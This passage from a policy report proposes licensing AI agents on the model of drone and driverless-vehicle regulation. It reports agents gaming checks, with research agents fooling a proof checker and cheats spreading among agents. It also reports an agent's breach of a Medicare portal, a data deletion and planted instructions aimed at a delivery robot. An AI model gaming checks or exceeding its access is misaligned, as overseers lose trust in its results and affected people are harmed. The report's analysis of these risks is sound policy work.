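Some evidence comes from less controlled settings. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes research agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the automatic checker, so the library stored its false proofs as accepted work, and other agents found them there. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which bad behaviour seems to have spread among OpenAI agents through a message board. The foundation cautions that it is unclear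 how strongly the behaviour spread, because the agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

An authority should therefore test agents in the groups they will work in, with access to each other's graded output. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and letting honest agents raise a warning before the code is accepted. Starting each job with a fresh agent may also help. After seeing a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

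### Limits on a whole fleet

The simplest way to limit accumulated risk is to cap total activity. If an authority would accept one serious failure a day from agents that fail once in 10,000 hours, it could allow 10,000 agent-hours a day. A cap also limits the number of copies that can fail together. But the authority would have to count every company's agent-hours and decide how to allocate them, and the cap would block useful work as well as prevent harmful failures.

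Another option is to demand more reliability as the fleet grows. In Blom and Jiang's formula, ten times as many deliveries require one-tenth the failure rate. Since each SAIL level also represents a tenfold change, a simple version for agents would add one level for every tenfold increase in total work.

Agent C was at level II when it handled 10,000 requests a month for one shop. If a supplier ran copies for 1,000 such shops, the agent would move to level V, which allows one failure in 100,000. To show that the agent meets this limit, the supplier would need about 300,000 requests without a failure, which the copies could complete in a day. Someone would still have to check the results, and a day without failures would provide little evidence about failures that all the copies share.

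This rule could be too strict for refunds. If each shop pays for its own agent's mistakes and can afford them, it makes little difference to a shop whether 999 others use the same product. The rule makes more sense when many agents can harm the same outsiders, such as customers whose addresses are in hundreds of databases. An authority should also count all copies of a product together. Otherwise, a supplier could avoid the higher level by dividing its fleet among smaller companies.

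Staged release is meant to limit the harm from bad updates. The supplier of Agent B could send each update to 100 of its 10,000 customers first. The "archive" fault would then cause about 40 wrong deletions among those customers on the first day, and the supplier could halt the release before the other 9,900 received the update.

Rarer faults take longer to appear. If a fault affects each copy once in 1,000 days on average, 100 copies would have to run for about 30 days to have a 95% chance of revealing it. A fault that occurs only at the end of the financial year could still go undetected. Staged release also doesn't protect against an attack that works on the version everyone already has.

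Using a mix of models would reduce the number of agents that fail at once. If the fleet of 10,000 that fails together were split equally between two unrelated models, it would lose 5,000 agents about every 14 years instead of 10,000 about every 27. The average number of failures would stay the same if the second model were as reliable as the first. The supplier would have to test both models.

But different models can share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that worked on several model families, and in Vaid's experiments every OpenAI model tested and two open models were more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Although Vaid didn't test this, a mixed team might still benefit from a model that reports faults, as Opus 5.5 did, because its warnings could reach the other models before a cheat was accepted.

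Approving a whole fleet would let an authority choose among these measures. An authority that sees only one company's application for Agent B cannot know that 9,999 other companies depend on the same update. An application for the fleet could state how many copies will run, what they share and how quickly the supplier can stop them all. It should also state how many simultaneous failures the supplier and its customers could repair.

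### Fixing every copy at once

Copies also have an advantage. Suppose Agent C has a fault that affects one request in a million. A single shop would see it about once in eight years and might treat it as a fluke. A supplier with 1,000 shops would hear of it about ten times a month, if the shops reported it, and one correction would then fix every copy. A retailer that found a similar mistake among 1,000 human clerks would have to retrain each of them.

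The supplier would send a correction through the same channel as a bad update, so a fast channel would spread either one quickly. The supplier could release ordinary updates in stages and keep the last tested version ready to restore quickly on every copy, but urgent security fixes couldn't wait for a month's trial on 100 copies.

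## Robots and driverless vehicles

SORA's method should transfer more easily to robots than to software agents, because its grades depend on measurements like weight, top speed, location and the number of people nearby, which officials can take for a robot. Robots also multiply more slowly, since a factory has to build each one, while a supplier can make 10,000 copies of a software agent overnight. Driverless cars are the best test, because regulators already license them and one company's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles.

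### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle can drive itself, such as on city streets with limits up to 35 mph, in dry weather or light rain, between 6 a.m. and midnight. It is close to a software agent's operating envelope, except that it describes what the maker built the vehicle to handle, and a permit may allow less.

Unlike a drone, which leaves its approved volume by moving, a driverless car can leave its operating domain while standing still, for example when fog comes down or a road crew puts out cones. The car therefore has to monitor its surroundings as well as its position. If it can't continue, it should reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a controlled stop away from traffic. A stopped car can still block an ambulance, so California requires companies to report vehicles that get stuck.

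### How California issues a permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026), a company must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then another 50,000 without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Heavy lorries need 500,000 miles at each stage.

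These miles are fairly weak evidence. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities where its robotaxis operate have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A company that drove 100,000 miles without an injury crash could rule out only rates above 30 per million, about eight times the human rate. It would need roughly 800,000 such miles to show that its cars were no worse than human drivers.

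Much therefore depends on the rest of the application, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out. The company names its operational design domain and certifies that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside it. It lists the conditions they can't handle, such as heavy rain, and explains how they will react if they encounter one. It also submits a safety case that covers AI safety and cybersecurity, among other things, and the DMV may bring in outside experts to review it. Local authorities receive a list of the public roads the vehicles will use, with the days and times.

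The permit has no expiry date, but expanding the service requires a new approval. The company must apply again if it wants to:

- change the level of automation
- use a new type of road
- raise the top speed by more than 15 mph
- enter a new area
- remove a restriction, such as one on driving in rain
- add a new vehicle model
- change the days or hours of operation

For most cars, each such application requires another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, warns companies to plan for the delay.

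A new version of the driving software is not on the list, so a company could replace the program that makes every driving decision and keep its permit, provided the vehicles stayed within the same conditions. Companies therefore do not have to reapply for every small correction, but the same omission would be a serious gap in a permit for Agent B, because a new model could completely change its behaviour.

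The DMV can restrict a permit as well as suspend it. It can cut the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, or require a test driver on board. Normally it gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company can then ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, and the restriction stays in place in the meantime.

### Waymo's ban from the freeways

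Waymo lost part of its permission in this way in November 2026. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November.

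The company had already tried to fix the problem. Its cars had driven into active construction zones on 18 May, and it paused freeway rides that month. In June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases, and later resumed the rides. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman who said the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions".

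The DMV acted without waiting for a crash. Waymo says the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. The company's rides on ordinary streets continued. A regulator that could only grant or cancel a whole permit might have hesitated to act on near misses. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company wanted to evaluate its performance.

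The three cars were on approved roads, but a road crew had changed the conditions there. All three entered the same closure, which also suggests a shared failure of the kind that makes a large fleet of software agents dangerous. Each car has to be built separately, which limits their number but doesn't stop them from making the same mistake.

Before it lets the cars back on freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Counting the closures the cars encountered and the closures they entered would measure this better than crashes per mile, because most freeway miles contain no closure. About 300 closures in a row without entering one would support a failure rate below 1 in 100, and the DMV might reasonably want far more.

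### What the safety record covers

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares the number of crashes they had, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts are approximate, and some are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
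|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers in the same areas, including drunk and tired ones, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

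The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has provided an outside check on Waymo's account of its driverless cars. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample was small.

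*Rise of the machines* reviewed reports of 736 crashes from several companies and kept only the 22% that its researchers judged a reasonable person would have reported. The study calls this method unsustainable as the number of incidents grows. Other companies don't publish their driverless miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. An authority for software agents could avoid this problem by requiring every operator to report completed tasks as well as failures.

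Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, so the results are strong evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on city streets, but they tell us almost nothing about safety on the roads from which the DMV removed the cars.

### International rules

A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must support their claims with a safety case and run a safety management system. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle-regulation site GlobalAutoRegs, summarizes a parallel UN text that requires virtual, track and road tests, plus monitoring after release.

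The regulation had not taken legal effect by early December. The United Nations (2026) received the draft, numbered 185, from the responsible committee on 28 July. Countries have six months from the UN's notice to object, so the earliest date for formal adoption is late January 2027. The underlying agreement sets the conditions for countries to recognise each other's approvals, so that a manufacturer would not have to repeat the same tests in each country.

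Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), but not robots that deliver parcels along the pavement. UN expert groups concluded that delivery robots might need their own category in future (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

EU law treats such robots more like machinery than cars. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027, includes safety requirements for "autonomous mobile machinery". It also requires an independent assessment of safety components whose behaviour keeps changing through machine learning. These rules cover the product rather than where it is used, so a robot could meet all of them and still be unsuitable for a narrow pavement outside a school.

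### A delivery robot on the pavement

Suppose a company wants to run 100 delivery robots in a city, each directed by a general-purpose AI model. The figures in this example are invented. A loaded robot weighs 40 kg and moves at 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times its speed squared, or 45 joules. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h has more than 4,000 times as much. If the company let the robot travel at 20 km/h in a cycle lane, its kinetic energy would rise about fourteenfold.

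The number of people nearby is also easy to estimate. If 600 people an hour walk along a pavement at 5 km/h, there is one person about every 8 metres. Suppose the robot's brakes fail and it rolls on for 5 metres, sweeping a third of the pavement's width:

people hit per failure = 0.12 people per metre × 5 metres × ⅓ = 0.2

If nobody stepped aside, one failure in five would hit someone, or one in 50 on a street with a tenth as many pedestrians. The drone table uses the same reasoning, but with the critical area instead of a strip of pavement.

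If one in 10,000 of these collisions killed someone, SORA's target of one death per million hours would allow one brake failure every 20 hours. That limit falls between levels I and II, so the robot would need level II, which allows one failure per 100 hours. But a target that counts only deaths is too lax for a slow machine. If one collision in 50 broke a bone, the 100 robots, each working ten hours a day at level II, would break a bone about every 25 days. The city would need a second target for injuries, which it could set from hospital records and crash tests, so the physical side of the problem looks manageable.

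The harm class used for Agents A, B and C excludes anything that could kill a person, however rarely, so it can't be used to grade these collisions. It can still be used to grade what the robot's model could do through software. The three versions below have the same body, speed and physical level (II).

| What the model can reach | Worst harm through software | Harm class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
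| One address and a lobby code that works once | Leak of one customer's address | 4 | III |
| The addresses of all customers | Leak of thousands of addresses | 7 | VI |
| A month of video from every robot | Leak of footage of thousands of people at their doors | 7 | VI |

An inspector who checked only the robot's weight, its speed and the number of pedestrians would approve all three versions on the same terms, even though the second and third could permanently harm thousands of people without touching them. The grades also assume that the codes open only shared lobbies. A robot that could unlock a flat would fall outside the scheme, because it might let in someone who meant to kill the person inside.

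The robot's exposure class is d, because strangers can talk to it or put written instructions in front of its cameras, and some of them want to steal a parcel or get into a building. A thief might tape a notice to a lobby entrance telling couriers to hold the door for residents. The company would have to test the robot against people who repeatedly try such tricks.

SORA's rule of taking the higher of two levels works here, because a broken hip and a leaked address list are separate accidents. If the robot had the full customer list, it would be at level VI. It would drop to level III if a separate dispatch system released one address at a time and deleted the video after each trip.

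The two sides overlap, however. The collision formula assumes that failures happen at random, but someone who hijacked the robot could wait for a crowd or steer it into traffic. A speed limiter and a bumper that cuts the power would reduce this danger, provided the model couldn't override them. The formula also leaves out physical harm that occurs without a collision, such as when a robot stops on a dropped kerb and forces a wheelchair user into the road.

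### AI on board a drone

SORA is meant for drones at every level of automation, from ones that a pilot steers to ones that fly themselves, and it has no separate grade for AI. If a neural network chooses where a drone should land in an emergency, the drone gets the same ground risk class and SAIL as it would without the network. At the two lowest SAILs, the operator doesn't have to show that the design is reliable, so the network might get no scrutiny.

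In *Navigating the black box*, Hernandez, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue for considering a drone's mission first. They say that drones with identical hardware and AI raise different ethical and legal questions in different settings, and that rules that depend on understanding an opaque system's decisions will work poorly. They offer policymakers a vocabulary rather than tested rules.

Their approach works best when something other than the AI can catch its mistakes. Ordinary software can check that the landing spot lies inside the permitted area. But if only the AI can detect whether people are standing there, the authority has to assess the AI itself.

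EASA's guidance for SAIL V and VI doesn't yet cover AI adequately. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposals cover AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leave more autonomous AI for later. A designer whose drone relies on a neural network with no pilot watching would still have to agree with EASA, case by case, on the evidence.

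## Who grants permission, who is responsible and what it costs

Agreeing on evidence case by case, as EASA does for AI on board a drone, takes expert officials a lot of time. European law therefore offers quicker procedures for simpler flights.

### Six routes to permission

| Route | What the operator does first | What the authority does first |
|---|---|---|
| Open category | Keeps to fixed limits | Nothing |
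| Standard scenario | Declares that it will follow a published list of precautions | Confirms that the declaration is complete |
| Predefined risk assessment | Applies, using a ready-made assessment | Checks the application and authorises the flight |
| Individual authorisation | Applies with its own assessment, usually SORA | Checks the assessment and authorises the flight |
| Operator certificate | Shows that its organisation can manage risk | Lets it approve some or all of its own flights |
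| Certified category | Gets certificates for the drone and itself | Certifies both |

The drone regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025) defines a standard scenario as a type of operation with a "precise list of mitigating measures". One scenario covers flights in towns if the drone stays within the pilot's sight, below 120 metres and over ground the operator controls. A surveyor photographing suburban roofs from 150 metres couldn't use it because the drone would be too high.

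A predefined assessment saves less work because the operator still has to apply to the national authority, but EASA says standard precautions benefit both sides.

The operator certificate is voluntary. EASA explains that, depending on the operator's maturity, the authority may let the operator skip the declaration for standard scenarios, approve its own flights under predefined assessments, or approve all its own flights in the specific category. The certificate takes more work at the start than a single authorisation, but an operator that surveys ten new towns a month would avoid ten applications each month.

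On every route through the specific category, the operator remains responsible for the flight. EASA's *UAS.SPEC.010 General provisions* requires the operator to keep checking whether its precautions are adequate and to update them where necessary. The operator keeps its duty to fly within the limits even when the designer supplies evidence about the drone or an outside reviewer checks that evidence.

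### The routes applied to the three agents

Agent A, which writes code in a disposable copy, could use the equivalent of the open category. The fixed limits might be no live data, no working credentials and no connection out of the copy. Its company would not need anyone's permission, but the authority could publish a technical standard for sealing the copy.

Agent C suits a standard scenario because thousands of shops want nearly the same refund agent. The authority could require a maximum refund of €30, a daily cap, an automatic check that the customer paid for the order, and a clerk who takes over after three refused requests. A shop would declare that it meets these conditions and attach an outside tester's report on the product. The supplier could pay for that report once and give it to every shop.

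Agent B needs individual authorisation, at least until the authority has seen enough database agents to write a predefined assessment. If the company let Agent B only suggest repairs, a declaration might be enough. None of the three agents could kill anyone, so none needs an equivalent of the certified category.

The operator certificate, which would let a company approve its own agents, is the riskiest route to copy. The first companies to qualify would probably be large AI developers with big safety teams, and one of these, OpenAI, was slow to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. An authority could limit self-approval to kinds of work it has already examined, and withdraw it whenever the company adds a new tool or model. A bank could then approve its fiftieth invoice agent itself, but would need the authority's approval for its first agent that moves money.

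### Risk categories written into the rule

America's proposed Part 108, for flights beyond the pilot's sight, would replace much of the individual assessment with fixed limits. Operators below the limits would need a permit, and most others would need a certificate. DLA Piper lists the limits for each use, including these:

| Use | Heaviest drone | Active drones | Densest area |
|---|---|---|---|
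| Parcel delivery | 25 kg | 100 | Category 3 |
| Surveying | 50 kg | 25 | Category 3 |
| Farming | 600 kg | 10 | Category 1 |
| Recreation | 25 kg | 1 | Category 3 |

Category 1 is remote or empty land, and category 5 is the centre of a major city. To get a certificate, an operator would need a safety management system, an approved training programme and validation tests. Even a permit holder would need approval for its flying area. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says the operator would have to state the area's boundaries and roughly how many flights it plans each day.

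Fixed limits make requirements easier to predict than SORA grades do. A delivery company can quickly see whether it needs a permit or a certificate. But fixed limits are cruder, because a company that adds a 101st drone would face much heavier requirements even if each flight were as safe as before.

*Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis from the American think tank CSIS, identifies a more serious flaw. Under the proposal, drones would have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but only in certain controlled airspace and over the densest cities. Population density is a good measure of how many people might be under a falling drone, but it doesn't reliably indicate how many crop dusters are flying nearby. SORA avoids this problem by grading the risk to people on the ground separately from the risk of a collision in the air. A rule for agents could have the same flaw if it used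 the size of the possible loss to decide whether to test for attacks. Agent C's losses are small, but it encounters far more fraudsters than an agent that maintains a hospital's internal records.

Part 108 would also make the organisation, rather than an individual pilot, responsible for safety. A certified operator would appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who can intervene in a flight. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. This arrangement suits agents, since nobody steers Agent B and it would make little sense to blame the engineer on duty for every bad repair. Agent B's company could name one manager who is responsible for the operating envelope and make sure someone on each shift can stop the agent.

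Operators would have to report any loss of control, any malfunction that takes a drone into an unauthorised area, and any flight that causes more than $500 of property damage. An equivalent rule could require a report whenever an agent uses a credential outside its envelope, even if it does no harm. A legal deadline might also have made OpenAI tell the Australian agency about the Medicare breach sooner.

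The proposal would also change right-of-way rules so that, under some conditions, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to yield to drones, according to Ryan. Pilots' groups object that many older aircraft can't reasonably carry the equipment to do so. Companies that run agents might similarly ask the public to adapt, for example by writing bug reports in a fixed format. That could be reasonable to ask of a software supplier's business customers, but not of someone whose only contact with the company is a mistaken bill.

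The FAA has been working on Part 108 for more than five years. It convened an advisory committee in June 2021, missed a legal deadline of September 2024 for a proposal, and published one in August 2025. The final rule went to the White House's regulatory reviewers on 10 July 2026 and was still there on 3 December, four days before its deadline. If an authority took five years to write limits for AI agents, companies would have replaced the models it had in mind long before it finished.

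### Approval rates and waiting times

Until the rule arrives, most American operators need a waiver or an exemption to fly beyond the pilot's sight. CEPA, a think tank, says the approval rate was 19% in 2024 and that complex applications took up to 24 months, but it cites no source for either figure.

The 19% seems to come from the trade association AUVSI. Its president, Michael Robbins, wrote in *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows* (Inside Unmanned Systems) that the estimated approval rate had risen from 9% in 2023 to 19% in 2024. He was discussing all waivers from the rules for small drones. The FAA approved 809 of these in 2024, including 203 for flights beyond the pilot's sight.

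If 809 approvals were 19% of applications, operators applied about 4,300 times. That fits official figures for all waivers fairly well. *FAA Should Improve Its Approach to Integrating Drones* (2023), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, counts 17,098 requests over fiscal years 2019 to 2021, or about 5,700 a year. The 19% therefore probably covers every kind of waiver, and the approval rate for flights beyond the pilot's sight could be higher or lower.

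The FAA approved about 20% of the requests in GAO's count and denied 63%. Officials said most denials were due to incomplete applications. The FAA's *Waiver Trend Analysis* says many applicants wrote two sentences or fewer, which is too little to show that a flight is safe.

The FAA shares some of the blame. Nine of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed said the agency hadn't made clear how to meet its requirements, and ten had received conflicting information from different offices. One office told an applicant it would get its waiver, and another later said it wouldn't. The interviews don't represent the whole industry, but GAO also read the FAA's guidance and found that it gave no examples of acceptable precautions against collisions.

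The 24-month wait is harder to trace, though some approvals have taken that long. McNabb (2025) reports in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* that government auditors found air carrier certificates for drone delivery companies once took 2.5 years on average. The FAA has since cut this to six to eight months. The drone maker Skydio says in *FAA Part 91 BVLOS Waiver Overhaul* that the wait for one kind of waiver fell from 14 months to about 30 days. Skydio sells drones to the agencies that apply, so it has an interest in making approval look easy.

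Approvals have also become more common. The auditors counted 190 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight by October 2024, and GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026) counts more than 1,000 by December 2025. If both used the same definition, the total grew more than fivefold in 14 months under the old rules. Comparable European figures are hard to find, partly because each country's authority handles its own applications.

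An operator may gain little from approval if it still has to pay people to supervise. In one FAA trial programme, operators made more than 44,000 flights beyond the pilot's sight, but on about 98% of them they still had to pay an observer to watch the airspace. Agent B's company would likewise still have to pay an engineer if its permission required one to approve every row.

Paperwork costs small operators more per flight. If an application takes 100 hours of work at €40 an hour, a surveyor who makes 20 flights under it pays €200 per flight, while a parcel company that makes 100,000 flights pays €0.04. Similarly, a small shop would pay more per use than a large retailer if each applied for permission to use Agent C. This is another reason to approve the product once and let shops declare that they use it as approved.

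Case-by-case approval would also overwhelm an authority for agents. Suppose 100,000 companies each made four material changes a year and each review took 20 hours. The authority would need about 5,000 full-time reviewers, or about 250 if 95% of the changes went through the open or declaration routes. These numbers are invented, but the lighter routes would probably have to handle nearly all changes.

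### The case for flying without asking

Some people in the drone industry want operators to need permission only for unusually dangerous flights. Anyone could make other flights without permission, but would be liable for any harm. One argument is that banning a useful flight can also lead to deaths. After Hurricane Helene cut off towns in North Carolina in 2024, the rule that pilots must keep drones in sight limited long flights over flooded roads and deliveries to isolated communities, according to CSIS. The consultancy PwC argues that drones remove much more risk than they introduce.

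Officials also have an incentive to be cautious. Newspapers may name an official who approves a flight that kills someone, but if the official delays a medical delivery service for a year, hardly anyone can identify the patients it would have helped. The burden of proof adds to this caution. For one type of waiver, the FAA requires applicants to show that the flight wouldn't adversely affect safety, or that it would provide an equivalent level of safety. Applicants proposing a new kind of operation may have no record with which to show either.

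The main argument against permissionless flying is that compensation can't bring back a dead bystander. The operator may also be too poor to pay, or the drone may be impossible to identify. These objections are much stronger for a heavy drone over a city than for a small one over a field. Canada has taken a middle course since November 2025 by allowing lower-risk flights beyond the pilot's sight without the usual individual authorisation, as Commercial UAV News reports.

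Permissionless use of an agent is easiest to justify when the company that runs it bears the loss and can reverse it. Agent A meets both conditions. Agent C mostly does, except when it wrongly refuses customers. Agent B doesn't, because customers would suffer if their orders disappeared, and the company couldn't recover the records.

### Who the operator is

When a homeowner orders a roof survey by drone, the survey firm is the operator because it decides where and how to fly. The homeowner and the drone's manufacturer are not. With AI agents, several parties often split that job. Suppose a developer runs a travel assistant on its own model, and another firm supplies the booking tool. A customer asks for a trip to Lisbon for under €300, and the assistant books a non-refundable flight for the wrong month.

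The developer should count as the operator because it chose which tools the assistant could use, could have required confirmation before payment, and could have stopped the assistant. The customer set the goal and connected a payment card, but couldn't inspect the model or the tool. The tool firm processed the booking it received. If the customer had downloaded a model, built the assistant and run it on a home computer, the customer would be the operator.

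This suggests a general test, that the operator is whoever decides what the agent can access and has the power to stop it. When different businesses hold those powers, the authority could refuse the application until one of them agrees in writing to be the operator. Otherwise each could plausibly blame another after an accident.

A contract alone can't solve the problem, however. A model supplier could make every small shop accept full responsibility for a refund agent that the shop has no means of testing. Each duty should go to the party able to carry it out:

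| Party | What it should answer for |
|---|---|
| Model developer | Accurate test results, known weaknesses, notice before updates |
| Tool supplier | Narrow permissions, a record of every action |
| Operator | The operating envelope, monitoring, stopping the agent, reporting failures |
| Outside reviewer | Competent tests, and disclosure of who paid for them |
| Customer | Honest instructions, and no deliberate misuse |

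The PocketOS deletion shows why the operator shouldn't be solely responsible. As the operator, PocketOS was at fault for leaving a token where its agent could reach it, but the hosting provider's blanket permissions put other customers at risk too. An authority that examined only PocketOS could have corrected that company's files without protecting any other customer.

The FAA plans to approve and regulate companies that supply traffic data and help keep drones apart. Drone operators could hire one of these companies or provide the service themselves. An existing process gives a proven traffic service faster review when another operator wants to use it. An authority for AI agents could approve a payment tool or a database connector in the same way, so that 1,000 shops wouldn't each have to prove that the same tool rejects oversized refunds.

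### Number plates for drones and agents

Remote identification, or Remote ID, works like an electronic number plate, with the drone broadcasting its identity and location by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. In the EU, an independent body verifies the equipment before sale, according to CEPA, and the operator's registration number is valid in every member state. CEPA criticizes the US for requiring broadcasts to reach receivers only 300 to 1,000 feet away.

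Robbins (2025), in *Testimony of Michael Robbins*, told Congress in June that about half of American drones complied with the rule, and took this as a sign that it wasn't working as intended. Partial compliance makes it hard to tell whether a silent drone is hostile. Suppose one drone in 1,000 is hostile and no hostile drone identifies itself. If half of the others are also silent, only about one silent drone in 500 is hostile. If 99% of the others broadcast, about one silent drone in 11 is hostile, and a police officer has much better reason to investigate.

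Alan Chan and other researchers proposed a similar system for AI in 2024. Each running copy of an AI system would have an identifier linked to information such as its safety certifications and whom to contact if it malfunctioned. A bank could look up an agent's operator before accepting the agent's payment order.

Identification is easier to enforce for agents than for drones, because a website can refuse any request that lacks a valid signature, while a stadium can't keep away a drone that doesn't broadcast its identity. The signature would have to be hard to copy, or a criminal's agent could use an honest company's identifier. It should also reveal as little as possible about the customer. A shop may need to know which company operates a shopping agent, but not where else the agent has shopped that day.

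Identifiers would work best for faulty or hijacked agents, because these usually keep using their normal accounts. If Agent B began sending thousands of strange requests to a supplier, the supplier could find Agent B's company and ask it to stop the agent. Identifiers would work much less well against an agent that hides. An agent that operates a browser through a person's login can look like that person, and a website that blocked everyone without an agent identifier would also block its human visitors.

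An identifier also isn't evidence of safety. A number plate tells the police who owns a car, but the brakes may still fail.

### No airspace to close

Aviation authorities can close airspace, but they can't always keep drones out. The National Football League recorded 2,845 drones in restricted airspace around its stadiums in the 2023 season. Until a recent change in the law, only a few federal agencies could legally jam or intercept a drone, as CSIS explains.

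Manufacturers' limits can also disappear. The Chinese drone maker DJI began using software in 2013 to keep its drones out of restricted areas and removed the hard limits in most countries in January 2025. Safeguards in an openly downloadable AI model are even less durable, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model to ignore them. A regulator can order the developer to stop distributing the model but can't recall copies already downloaded.

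It can still regulate the places where an agent does its work. Someone in another country may run a downloaded model on a private computer, but the agent can take money from a French bank account only if the bank accepts the order. The bank could require a registered operator for automated payments, limit new accounts to small sums, and refuse requests from unknown agents. Cloud companies could make similar checks before renting out large numbers of computers. These controls would miss an agent that runs on its owner's machine and only posts lies on a small forum.

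Foreign operators who want to do business openly are easier to reach. An authority could require them to appoint a local representative who can receive orders and pay fines. It could also recognise approvals from countries with similar rules. The Part 108 proposal would require an agreement between the United States and the country where a drone is made, and its critics call this a backdoor ban on Chinese drones. A similar rule for AI models could become a form of trade protection, and it wouldn't stop people from downloading foreign models.

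None of this would stop a determined criminal from running an agent without permission. An authority for agents should therefore use approval to make honest operators more careful, and rely on the police and better-defended systems against criminals.

### What current law requires of agents

No major legal system yet requires prior approval for AI agents in general.

| Rules | What they cover | Prior permission for an ordinary business agent? |
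|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI systems, with the main duties set by intended use | No |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | No, it is voluntary |
| US standards work | Agent security and identity | No, it is voluntary |
| China's generative AI rules | AI services offered to the public | Sometimes |

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its heaviest duties would probably not apply to an agent that corrects stock records, but they would apply if the same agent screened job applicants. For such high-risk uses, the supplier must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. The company that uses the system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its logs. A company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties.

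In most high-risk cases, the supplier assesses its own compliance before sale. An outside body must check some systems, including certain biometric ones, and police normally need prior authorisation to use live facial recognition in public. The high-risk duties were due from August 2026 but have been postponed to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Agents B and C would probably fall outside the high-risk group, although Agent C would have to tell customers they are dealing with an AI.

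The Act also applies to companies abroad if people in the EU use their system's output. That gives European authorities a legal claim against a foreign operator, but they may struggle to enforce it against one with no office, customers or money in Europe.

Singapore's guidance is closer to the drone approach. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises companies to choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide which actions need a person's approval, and test and monitor the agent. Agent B's table of limits would be a reasonable way to follow this advice, but nobody has to approve the table.

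In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST launched an initiative on AI agents that covers their security and identity. Its standards could matter without becoming law if customers and insurers asked for them. For example, a shared test of how well agents resist planted instructions would let a shop compare two refund agents.

China comes closest to requiring permission. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI services capable of shaping opinion or mobilising people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. In practice, regulators expect developers to register such models before launch. But the review focuses heavily on what a model might say, so it is a poor substitute for checking what Agent B can delete. The rules also don't cover systems that a company uses only internally.

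### Approval by insurers, platforms or customers

A government could leave most decisions to private companies with a stake in the agents' safety, such as insurers. An insurer loses money if it charges too little to cover a dangerous agent. It could charge Agent C's company less if the company set a daily cap on refunds, and it could refuse to cover Agent B without a tested backup. Insurers could also change their terms every year, much faster than the FAA has changed its rules.

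Insurance works less well when agents fail together. In the earlier example, a fleet of 10,000 copies averages one failure a day. If each copy works for a different company and each failure costs €50,000, the average loss is about €18 million a year, or €1,825 per company. If the failures are independent, an insurer can collect that amount plus a margin and pay claims as they arrive. If all the copies fail at once, the insurer faces a bill of €500 million about every 27 years, possibly in its first month. It would need huge reserves or would have to exclude shared failures, which are the ones an authority should worry about most.

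Insurers also have little reason to prevent harm that nobody claims for. A customer who loses €10 to a wrongly refused refund probably won't sue, even if thousands of others lost the same amount.

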